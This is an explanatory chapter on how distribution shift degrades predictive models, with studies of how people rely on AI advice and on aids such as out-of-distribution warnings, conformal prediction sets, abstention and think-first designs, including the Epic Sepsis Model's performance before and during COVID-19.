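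## What happens when a case is unlike the model's training data?

A model that was accurate when a hospital bought it can become misleading, because the patients, their diseases or the way staff record them may change. The model still produces a score for every patient, and the explanation beside an inaccurate score looks much like the one beside an accurate score. In experiments, people have seldom made up for a model's weakness on unfamiliar cases, although they do better when a warning points out what is unusual about the case.

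### How new cases come to differ from old ones

Distribution shift is a change between the training data and the cases that a model meets in use. A single case unlike those in the training data is an out-of-distribution case. To see what can change, it helps to write the pattern in the training data as a product of two parts:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is a patient's readings and *y* is whether the patient has sepsis. *P(x)* is how often each set of readings occurs, and *P(y|x)* is how often patients with those readings have sepsis.

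New kinds of input change the input distribution, *P(x)*. Suppose a hospital trained its sepsis model on adults and then starts using it on children. A healthy two-year-old may breathe 30 times a minute, which would be alarming in an adult, and the model could not have learned the difference from its training data.

The relation between input and outcome, *P(y|x)*, can also change while the inputs look the same. The *Environment and Distribution Shift* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, customers notice and all start wearing Oxfords without becoming any more likely to repay, so the lender's use of the model causes the shift.

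Sometimes a recorded variable changes its meaning. Some laboratories report lactate in millimoles per litre and others in milligrams per decilitre, which gives a number about nine times as large for the same amount. If a hospital's laboratory switched units and nobody adjusted the software, a healthy reading of 1 would reach the model as 9, a sign of extreme danger. Lecture slides from MIT give a real example, the American move from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the codes that hospitals use to record diagnoses. The old and new codes don't match one to one, so a model that relied on an old code may have no exact replacement for it.

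In the formula, a change of units looks like a change in the disease, because a lactate of "9" now goes with a different risk of sepsis. But someone can correct the units in an afternoon, whereas if the disease has changed, the hospital has to collect new outcomes before it can retrain the model.

### Why a wrong prediction can look certain

Consider an invented model that predicts a patient's risk of a complication from age alone. Like many medical risk scores, it works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

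$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -6 + 0.08 \times \text{age}$$

For a 70-year-old, the log-odds are −0.4, which corresponds to a risk of 40%. If a clerk types 190 instead of 70, they are 9.2, and the risk is over 99.9%. Suppose the average patient has a risk of 25%. A feature attribution would then show the following:

| Age entered | Log-odds | Predicted risk | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −4.4 | 1% | age −24 points |
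| 70 | −0.4 | 40% | age +15 points |
| 190 | 9.2 | over 99.9% | age +75 points |

The last attribution is faithful because the age did produce the prediction. But it has the usual format and doesn't indicate that 190 is an age no one has ever reached.

The model makes its most confident prediction for the 190-year-old, the patient least like those in its training data. Its formula extends the trend in that data in a straight line, and the further an input lies along the line, the closer the predicted risk gets to 0% or 100%. A high confidence score therefore doesn't mean that the training data included many similar patients. Many neural networks extrapolate in a similar way. Models built from decision trees usually don't, and would treat the 190-year-old like the oldest patients in the training data. This makes the error less dramatic, but not necessarily smaller for every patient.

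A doctor would spot the age of 190 at once, and a simple range check would stop it before it reached her. The 20-year-old is harder to catch because an age of 20 looks normal. But if everyone in the training data was over 40, the model's 1% estimate is as much an extrapolation as its 99.9% estimate. If 10% of 20-year-olds actually get the complication, the model understates their risk by a factor of about eight.

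A missing group is even harder to notice when its values all look ordinary. People who have had a transplant take drugs that suppress the immune system, and they may have a serious infection without much fever. If the training data left them out, a sepsis model could give a patient a lower score because of a temperature of 37°C, and the attribution would list the temperature as a reason for the low score. Every number in the record is correct and within the usual range. A doctor can catch this mistake only if she knows about the transplant and knows that the drugs can mask a fever, much as someone had to know about the broken leg to correct the prediction of Meehl's formula.

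The model's average accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either. If the model is correct for 90% of 980 ordinary patients and 50% of 20 transplant patients, its overall accuracy is 89.2%.

### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people can catch this sort of error when the model is simple enough to follow. The two-feature version computed the price as

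$$\$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

The model predicts prices well for ordinary apartments, where extra bathrooms usually come with extra bedrooms. But it predicts $1,516,000 for a 726-square-foot, one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, compared with $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom. Few buyers would pay an extra $700,000 for two spare bathrooms.

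The researchers made up this apartment, so it has no true price, and they could measure only how far people departed from the model's estimate. Another unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature formula priced it at $1,190,000. Seeing a model's estimate had helped people price ordinary apartments, but for this one, people who saw an estimate made larger errors than people who had no model.

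Seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment in the first two experiments, and distraction may not be the only reason. Everyone first had to guess what the model would predict. People who knew the formula could guess the inflated price, while the others seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, and guessed too low. That low guess was still on the screen when they gave their final answer, and may have pulled the answer down.

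The third experiment avoided this by asking people to price all the apartments themselves before hearing about any model. With their own estimates in front of them, people who saw the formula corrected the mistake about as well as the others. In the fourth experiment, 800 new participants neither guessed the model's output nor gave their own estimates beforehand. Those who saw the formula again did worse, so the guessing can't be the whole explanation.

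Half of the people in the fourth experiment saw a message in red above each of two apartments, telling them that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take this into account. Their estimates were further from the inflated price than those of people who got no message. Among people who got the message, seeing the formula made no difference for the 726-square-foot apartment (p = 0.996). For the other apartment, which was even stranger, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, people who saw the formula may still have corrected the price slightly less, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.10).

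This is good evidence that people had overlooked the layout, because every fact in the message was already on the screen. It is weaker evidence about warnings in practice. The message appeared only when the model was badly wrong, and it named the two features that mattered. Real software would also flag apartments that the model had priced correctly.

The formula did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues find the model's weakness. They designed the unusual apartments after noticing how much the formula would add for each bathroom. A developer with time to search for such cases can use a transparent model this way, but a person pricing one apartment after another apparently doesn't.

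### Do people rely less on the model when they should?

A model's accuracy usually drops on unfamiliar cases, so people have more chance to improve on it. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, looked for this effect in three tasks. In two of them, participants read records of American defendants. One task was to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, and the other was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, participants read a short online biography and guessed which of five professions the person had.

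The researchers trained the models on only part of the data. The models for defendants had seen nobody under 25 in one task and nobody under 26 in the other, and the model for biographies had seen no text shorter than 281 characters. Each participant then judged ten familiar cases and ten unfamiliar ones. There were 1,296 participants per task, and those who worked without any help from the AI give the comparison between people and models:

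| Task | People, familiar | AI, familiar | People, unfamiliar | AI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The AI's lead over people shrank on the unfamiliar cases in every task. In the two tasks with defendants, both people and the AI were less accurate on young defendants, but the AI's accuracy fell further. Neither was much better at predicting which young defendants would get into trouble than random guessing, which would have scored 50%.

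On familiar cases, participants who had the AI's help did worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases, no group did significantly better than the AI, though some groups judging young defendants did slightly better.

Liu and colleagues also report that people agreed less often with the AI's wrong predictions about young defendants than about older ones. They take this as a sign that people can recognise an AI's mistakes on unfamiliar cases. But in the task about release terms, participants who never saw the AI's predictions also matched its wrong ones less often for young defendants, and they can't have been rejecting its mistakes. On biographies, people agreed with wrong predictions about equally often whether the text was short or long.

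Some participants could change a defendant's age or record and see how the AI's prediction changed. This didn't make them more accurate or less likely to accept wrong advice than people who saw fixed highlights, although those judging defendants found the AI's help more useful. People who used the controls were also more likely to name age as an important factor in their decisions about release, and race and sex in decisions about reoffending. For a defendant aged 22, moving the age slider would have shown only how the model extrapolates, because its training data included no one that young.

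The participants were online workers, not judges, and the researchers chose the age limits and test cases that made the model's accuracy fall the most. A milder shift would presumably leave people even less room to improve on the model.

More worryingly, the randomised experiment in *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) found that people relied on the model more for unfamiliar cases than for familiar ones. Teaching people that a model may perform differently on different data reduced this overreliance, but showing them charts of the data and of the model's performance did not seem to help. Unfamiliar cases may also be harder for people, who then have less confidence in their own answers and rely on the model just when it is weakest. The results for the biographies partly fit this account, since people accepted more of the AI's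 correct predictions when the text was short, apparently because it gave them less information.

### Telling people which cases are unusual

A shop manager who gives a forecast the same weight in a festival week as in any other week is failing to adjust for an unusual case. *Warnings and Endorsements*, by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, studied this problem with an AI that needed a larger correction on unusual cases than on ordinary ones.

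People could evidently learn how much to correct the AI, but not when to correct it. Their corrections were too similar from one case to the next, and those who faced a mixture of ordinary and unusual cases ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than people who faced only one kind.

In a second experiment, a warning that a case had values outside the usual range cut the distance between people's predictions and the best prediction by an average of 35%. An "endorsement", a message that the values were ordinary, cut it by 28%, and using both cut it by 49%. Endorsements can help because people who correct every case by a moderate amount change the ordinary ones too much. In a third experiment, the messages still helped when some cases were only just outside the range of the training data.

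By contrast, more information about the AI's advice doesn't necessarily help people see when that advice is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 61.8% of people's decisions were appropriate when they saw only the AI's overall advice, and 66.9% were when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data. They did better because they followed correct advice more often, but they were not detectably better at overriding wrong advice. When they overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. The tasks differ too much to compare these results directly with those for warnings. Unlike an attribution, though, a warning indicates whether the model has learned from similar cases.

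### The sepsis model before and during the pandemic

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known example of the distribution shift hospitals had to deal with when COVID-19 arrived. Epic developed it on about 405,000 hospital visits in three American health systems between 2013 and 2015. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, all from before the pandemic.

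Epic's sepsis model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic's own documents had reported 76% to 83%. At the threshold the researchers used, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 67% of all patients with sepsis.

Distribution shift may explain part of the gap between Michigan's results and Epic's. The patients were different, and the doctors' habits may have been too. Those habits matter because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the same order may go with a different risk in another hospital. But Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic, and a model can score worse under a new definition even if the patients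 are the same.

In the spring of 2020, hospitals cancelled routine operations and admitted patients with COVID-19, a disease that was not in the model's training data. In a second study, Wong and colleagues counted the model's alerts in 24 American hospitals. Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled (1.43/0.65 = 2.2). The University of Michigan's hospital turned off its alerts in April.

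The count doesn't show how many of the extra alerts were false. The patients who remained were sicker on average, and severe COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, so a perfect model would also have raised more alerts per patient. The extra alerts made the same work for nurses whether they were true or false. An explanation of each alert would have listed the fast breathing and the fever, which were real, but would not have mentioned that a new virus could cause both.

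Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. It relies less on antibiotic orders, uses a more standard definition of sepsis, and lets each hospital train it on its own patients before using it. Local training should reduce differences in the model's performance between hospitals, but it can't prepare the model for a disease that appears after training.

Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, later found a problem with the original model that local training might not solve. When they counted only the scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the test for bacteria in the blood, the model did no better than chance. Much of its apparent accuracy had come from patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

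### Familiar questions with one change

Language models have learned from so much text that it is hard to say which cases are unlike their training data. Researchers can instead slightly change a question that the models answer well. Bedi and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with 68 multiple-choice questions like those in American medical licensing exams. They replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers", which then became the right choice. The patient's symptoms and the medical facts stayed the same.

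Every model tested did worse when the correct diagnosis was missing from the list of options. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, and by about 37 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o. A model that had worked out the diagnosis from the symptoms should have detected that it was missing. The larger drops suggest that some models had partly learned which option usually goes with a certain description.

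Other readings of this result are possible. Choosing "none of the other answers" requires confidently rejecting every alternative, which is harder than recognising a correct diagnosis, so doctors would probably do somewhat worse on such questions too. With 68 questions, a drop of 9 points is only six answers. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and since the reasoning model lost the least, newer ones may lose less still. But the test is a good reason not to assume that a model will do as well with patients who don't fit the standard description as it does on an exam.

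### How software finds unusual cases

Out-of-distribution detection scores each new case by how much it differs from the training data. The simplest version checks whether each input is within its usual range. This would catch an age of 190 but miss an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because both numbers are common on their own.

To catch unusual combinations, software can use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the average while allowing for inputs that normally rise and fall together. For two inputs, it is

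$$d^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

*z*₁ and *z*₂ are the number of standard deviations by which each input differs from its average, and *ρ* is the correlation between them. Suppose heart rate and breathing rate have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data. A patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has *d*² = 2.5. If readings follow a bell curve, about 29% of patients are at least that far out. A patient whose heart rate is 1.5 standard deviations above average but whose breathing rate is 1.5 *below* has *d*² = 22.5, and only about one patient in 77,000 would be at least that far out, even though neither reading is unusual on its own.

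Other methods learn the shape of the training data without assuming a bell curve. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) uses two such methods. One draws a boundary around most of the training cases and flags any case outside it. The other trains a neural network to place the training cases close together, then flags new cases that land far from them.

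Whatever the method, someone has to decide how unusual a case must be before the software flags it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are unlike the training data, and the software flags 90% of them and 5% of the others. It then flags 18 unusual patients and 49 ordinary ones, so only 27% of its warnings are correct. Doctors may tire of the warnings.

A model can also judge an unusual case correctly. A patient may be the first from a distant town and still have a typical infection, which the model gets right. A more serious problem is that these detectors check only the inputs, so they may miss a change in the relation between input and outcome. An applicant in Oxford shoes looks just like the reliable borrowers in the lender's old records, and the transplant patient with a normal temperature looks like many healthy people in the training data.

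A hospital can find such faults only by comparing predictions with patients' outcomes, separately for each group it has reason to worry about. Collecting enough outcomes may take months. A shift in the inputs can show up much faster. For example, a change of units would multiply the average lactate by nine within a day.

### Is a person any better on these cases?

Once software has flagged a case, it can show a warning, or it can abstain, which means withholding its advice and leaving the decision to a person. In the systems that Gao and colleagues study, either the algorithm or a person makes each decision alone, and a program called a router chooses between them. The router learns from past cases which of the two is likely to do better. When a new case is unlike those, the router's estimate of how well the algorithm will do may be as wrong as the algorithm's decision. Gao and colleagues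 therefore add a detector that sends unfamiliar cases to a person.

One plausible reason to route unusual cases to people is that people can often adapt to new situations. In research on pricing, people did better than an algorithm on individual quotes with unique characteristics. But routing a case to a person helps only if the person is more accurate than the model *on that case*, and a drop in the model's accuracy doesn't guarantee this.

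In Liu and colleagues' data, sending every unfamiliar case to an unaided person would have gained 0.9 correct decisions per 100 on release terms, but lost 1.6 on reoffending and 8.2 on professions. The model that predicted professions from biographies was less accurate on short texts, but it was still more accurate than the people.

An imprecise detector makes matters worse, because it also sends people ordinary cases that the model handles well. Suppose a court used the detector that flags 18 unusual cases and 49 ordinary ones in every 1,000, and people and the model were as accurate as in the task about release terms. The expected change in the number of correct decisions would be

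$$18 \times 0.009 - 49 \times 0.075 \approx -3.5$$

The court would lose more correct decisions on the ordinary cases than it gained on the unusual ones. But it could easily gain overall if the model failed completely on unusual cases. For example, if people were 50 percentage points more accurate than the model on the 18 unusual cases, the court would make about five more correct decisions overall.

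These participants had only the inputs the model had already used. A professional is most likely to beat the model when she has other information. A nurse can ask the patient's age and correct the 190 in seconds. A doctor who knows that the laboratory has changed its units can convert the reading, and one who has treated transplant patients for years knows not to be reassured by a normal temperature. A junior doctor who has never met such a patient may be extrapolating as much as the model. She might do better to call a specialist, and a router that sends cases to people should take into account who will receive each one.

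Routing unusual cases to staff also depends on the staff having time to review them. In a normal week, a detector might flag a few of a ward's patients each day. During a sudden shift like the arrival of COVID-19 in 2020, it could flag most new patients at once, when the staff are busiest and the disease is as new to them as to the model.

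## What else helps people use a model's advice?

A hospital can help its doctors use a sepsis alert without explaining how the model works, for example by showing how often the alerts are right or by warning when a patient is unlike those in the training data. Researchers have also tried listing several possible answers, withholding some of the advice, making people think before they see the advice, and teaching them where the model fails. Some of these methods have produced larger gains than explanations usually do, but most participants in the studies were online volunteers, and every method has drawbacks.

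| Method | How it might help | Main cost | Who has tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction set | Lists more answers when the model is less sure | The person still has to choose, sometimes from a long list | Lay people |
| Abstention | Leaves people with less advice to weigh | No help on some cases | Lay people |
| Thinking first | People form their own view before they see the advice | Effort, and more rejection of good advice | Lay people, veterinary radiologists |
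| Evidence for and against | People compare the options themselves | More to read | Lay people, some doctors |
| Information about the task setting | People notice conditions in which the model fails | Time and mental effort | Lay people |
| Training | People learn which advice to doubt | Someone has to find the model's weaknesses first | Mostly lay people |

### A list instead of a single answer

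Suppose a model estimates the probabilities of four causes of a patient's breathlessness. If the screen shows only the likeliest cause, the doctor can't tell whether another came a close second. A prediction set would list one diagnosis when the model is sure and several when it isn't. Conformal prediction is a way of deciding which diagnoses to list, so that the right one is missing no more often than the hospital has chosen to allow. With 99 past patients and an error rate of 10%, it works like this:

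1. The hospital picks 99 patients whose diagnosis it knows and whom the model did not see in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each patient, software takes the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis and subtracts it from 1. If the model gave the correct diagnosis 70%, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the model was far off.
3. The software sorts the 99 scores and finds the 90th smallest. Suppose this cut-off is 0.85.
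4. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis that would score 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

| New patient | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Narrowed airways | Clot in the lung | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 5% | 3% | 1% | Pneumonia |
| B | 46% | 38% | 10% | 6% | Pneumonia, heart failure |
| C | 30% | 27% | 23% | 20% | All four |

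With *n* calibration cases and an error rate of *α*, the position of the cut-off in the sorted list is

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the example, (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.

To see why this works, imagine adding the score of the new patient's true diagnosis to the other 99. If the new patient comes from the same population, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The list includes the true diagnosis whenever the score lands in one of the first 90 places, so

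$$P\bigl(y \in C(x)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where *x* is the patient's readings, *y* is the true diagnosis and *C(x)* is the list. The guarantee doesn't require a good model. A poor one gets the same guarantee, but usually needs longer lists to meet it.

### When the guarantee fails

The argument assumes that the new patient could just as well have been one of the 99, which statisticians call exchangeability. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the model does worse on the hospital's new patients, more of their scores will land above the old cut-off. If 30% do, the lists will leave out the right diagnosis for 30% of patients, while the screen still shows an error rate of 10%. In early 2020 no list could have included COVID-19, because no model had it as an option.

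The guarantee is also an average over all patients, so it can hide failures in a small group, such as transplant patients, just as a model's overall accuracy can.

Having few calibration cases causes another problem. With only nine, the formula sets the cut-off at the highest score, and the 90% guarantee still holds on average across hospitals. But by chance, about 13% of hospitals using nine cases would get lists that contain the right diagnosis less than 80% of the time. With 99 cases, the lists will usually contain it between about 83% and 95% of the time. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may rely on too few cases because the guarantee holds for any number.

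Showing that a system meets a strict limit on rare, serious errors takes far more data than showing it meets a looser one. To be 95% confident that a system makes such errors in fewer than 1% of severe cases, a hospital would have to check 299 severe cases and find no such errors. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested a method for certifying such limits in three medical imaging settings. The method could certify a 5% limit for COVID-19 and skin images, but none of the three settings had enough severe cases to certify a 1% limit.

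### Do people choose well from the list?

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared two ways of using a model's list of possible answers, with 2,751 online participants who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. Working alone, people were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%. Some participants had to choose from the list, while others could also pick "Other" and name any category. Those who had to stay on the list did better over the whole range of error rates worth considering, apparently because going outside it lost more correct answers than it gained.

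If people must choose from the list, the designer has to decide how long to make it. A short list leaves out the right answer more often, but a long one makes that answer harder to pick. With invented numbers:

| Error rate allowed | Right answer is on the list | Person picks it when it is there | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 99% | 79% |
| 10% | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| 2% | 98% | 85% | 83% |

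The best list is therefore not the one with the strongest guarantee.

These participants had no information about the photographs that the model lacked. A doctor might know that the patient has just returned from a country with malaria, but she can't use that knowledge if the system's list omits malaria and she can't enter a diagnosis outside it. Even without such knowledge, a person who would have been right alone will be wrong if the list omits the answer. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) shows how to limit how often this happens. Using data from two experiments, the paper finds that stricter limits on this harm lower average accuracy.

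In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) let people answer freely. They randomly assigned 450 online participants to one of three tasks: recognising objects photographed from odd angles, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Within each task, some people had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set. The researchers set the conformal sets' error rate so that both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

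People given conformal sets were significantly more accurate in all three tasks than people given three answers, and the differences were of medium size. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers. Conformal sets didn't consistently make people faster.

Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer, which is effectively an ordinary recommendation plus a sign that the model's confidence is high. No group saw only the model's best answer, so we can't tell from the trial whether sets are better than a plain recommendation. People with sets did worse on emotions and names than the model's best answer would have done alone (67.2% on emotions), but better than the model on objects.

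In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), 600 online participants labelled photographs with no help, with the model's best answer and its probability, with the model's ten best answers and their probabilities, or with a conformal set. On ordinary photographs, people did no better with sets than with the other displays, and sometimes did worse. On photographs that the researchers had blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost, sets gave people some advantage.

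The guarantee no longer applied to the spoiled photographs, but their lists became much longer and so still contained the right label most of the time. This is encouraging, because these are the cases where a person most needs to know that the model's prediction is uncertain. Other kinds of shift may not increase the model's uncertainty, and the lists would then stay short. Long lists are also hard to use. Even among ordinary photographs, about one in 20 had a list of more than 100 of the 1,000 possible labels.

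Both trials used lay people. The closest evidence from professionals is the experiment in which radiologists saw GPT-4's five ranked diagnoses and followed most of the wrong ones. The list always had five entries, so the radiologists couldn't use its length to judge the model's confidence. A conformal set might help them more, but it could equally look complete when the correct diagnosis is missing.

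Even a perfectly rational doctor wouldn't know exactly how to use a prediction set, because, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out, the best way to use one is underdefined. A set containing pneumonia and heart failure could mean that they are equally likely, or that one is ten times as likely as the other. To decide whether to give antibiotics, the doctor needs to compare the probability of pneumonia with her threshold for treating it. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, the hospital would do better to show them.

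### Giving less advice

A system that abstains on some cases gives the doctor no help with them, but abstaining may affect how she treats the advice she does get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 online participants, who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. People chose an option, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

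For half the participants, chosen at random, the AI withheld its advice on two of the middle four decisions and displayed "No advice available." These people had read that the AI would advise them when it judged its input to be useful. The others always got advice. On the last two decisions, everyone got advice to switch to a good option that they hadn't chosen, and the researchers measured how often people accepted it:

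| Participants | Always got advice | Had some advice withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skills highly (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Withholding advice made participants who rated themselves as experts more willing to accept it later. Willingness fell among the other participants, but not significantly, and the difference between the two groups' reactions was significant (p = 0.016). The effect depended on how good people thought they were, not on how often they had chosen well before seeing the advice.

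Among the self-rated experts who always got advice, acceptance fell as the experiment went on, while those who had a break from it stayed about as receptive as before and reported less mental effort. Wolczynski and colleagues think that weighing advice against one's own opinion is tiring, and that confident people have to do more of it. By their estimate, though, the reduced effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

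Irritation may explain some of the rest. When one group got no advice from the AI, the other group got advice to switch to the second good option, even if they had already picked the first. This advice was pointless, and a confident person might well stop listening after getting it. The researchers found no sign that people who got more disagreement from the AI accepted less advice later, but they could check this only among the few dozen self-rated experts who always got advice.

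The AI's advice was also always good, so accepting more of it could do no harm. If the model had made mistakes, the same people might also have accepted more bad advice. The software withheld advice at random, whereas a real system would withhold it on the hardest cases, where a novice most wants help. Real experts might react as the self-rated ones did, particularly if they get dozens of alerts a day, but the experiment didn't require participants to be financial professionals.

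### Thinking before seeing the advice

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step in a procedure that interrupts quick, automatic decisions. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) tested three of these on 199 online participants who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals with a simulated AI's help. Some people had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, so that it couldn't sway their first answer, and could then change that answer. Some had to wait for the suggestion. Others saw it only if they clicked a button. A comparison group immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation.

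People followed the AI's mistakes less often when the design forced them to think than when they saw the suggestion and explanation straight away. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance the most. People who said in a questionnaire that they enjoy mental effort also benefited more than others, so the designs may do least for those most inclined to accept advice without thinking.

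In an experiment reported in *Who Goes First?*, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the advice less useful, although the extra step didn't make them slower.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose that giving an opinion first lowers the share of right advice a doctor follows from 92% to 85%, and the share of wrong advice from 55% to 35%. Suppose also that she gets the answer right whenever she rejects wrong advice. The change in correct decisions per 100 cases would be:

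| Model is right in | Good advice lost | Mistakes avoided | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 cases | 4.2 | 8.0 | +3.8 |
| 90 of 100 cases | 6.3 | 2.0 | −4.3 |

Giving her own opinion first makes the doctor better at telling right advice from wrong in both rows, but with the more accurate model she would do better without this step. If a hospital knows which kinds of case the model often gets wrong, it could ask for an opinion first only on those.

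### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller argues that software should help people evaluate possibilities themselves instead of recommending one and explaining it. A recommendation, he says, leaves people only the choice of accepting or rejecting it, whereas experts normally consider several possibilities and look for evidence that would tell them apart. With the software he proposes, a doctor would name a diagnosis she is considering and see the evidence for and against it. She could then do the same for another.

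One way to measure the evidence is to ask how much more common a finding is if the diagnosis is right than if it is wrong:

$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log \frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{diagnosis})}{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{not that diagnosis})}$$

Suppose a breathless patient has either pneumonia or heart failure, and the two are initially equally likely. Fever occurs in 60% of such patients with pneumonia and 15% of those with heart failure, so it multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 4. Swollen legs occur in 10% of those with pneumonia and 50% of those with heart failure, so they divide the odds of pneumonia by 5. A patient with both symptoms therefore has 4 to 5 odds of pneumonia, or a 44% chance. A program that gave only the more likely diagnosis would output "heart failure" without showing that the evidence is almost evenly balanced.

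If the doctor knows that the patient's legs are swollen because of an old injury, she can ignore that line, and the odds of pneumonia become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. This is valid as long as the findings are independent within each diagnosis. Subtracting a line from the sepsis alert's attribution was not valid, because lactate and breathing rate had a joint effect.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Thao Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) compared showing people evidence for and against each option with giving them a recommendation and an explanation. People who saw the evidence for and against made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI's mistakes, but they also missed slightly more of its good advice.

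A study of fact-checking had less favourable results. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness, Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Chenglei Si and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. Workers who read a language model's explanation relied on it too much when it was wrong. Showing workers one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false reduced this over-reliance, but these workers did not do significantly better than those who used a search engine instead. A language model can write a plausible argument for a false claim, so seeing arguments for both sides doesn't mean that both have good evidence.

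The medical imaging study also offers some support, because doctors accepted an AI's mistakes less often when they saw contrasting explanations. But they were still judging an AI's advice, so the study doesn't show how well they would decide with evidence alone. Miller's proposal would also be hardest for someone who doesn't know which diagnoses to consider.

### Information about the task setting

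A display can describe the conditions in which a person has to decide, rather than explain the model. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), online participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe along a path the computer had planned. Everyone saw six charts of the planned landing, which showed, for instance, how hot the probe would get. Some first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms near the landing site, and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. All participants gave an opinion, saw whether the computer agreed, and then made a final decision.

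In the first experiment, with 90 people, the computer was always right. Before seeing its advice, people who had seen the conditions gave the same answer as the computer more often than those who hadn't. After seeing the advice, people agreed with it about 90% of the time whether or not they had seen the conditions. In the second experiment, with 90 other people, the computer was right in only 60% of cases. People who knew the conditions followed its wrong advice less often (p = 0.0006), but found the task more mentally demanding.

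Some participants also had to mark each of the six charts as good, bad or uncertain, which forced them to look at every one. This had no significant effect on their agreement with the computer and tended to make the task more frustrating. Making people work through the material evidently isn't enough if they can't tell from it when the advice is wrong.

Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, then compared this information with explanations, using the computer that was right 60% of the time. The explanation was a sentence naming the charts behind the computer's advice. People made the right final decision in about 70% of cases with neither the information nor the explanation, and in about 80% with either or both. Those who had only the explanation accepted the computer's advice somewhat more often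 when they disagreed with it.

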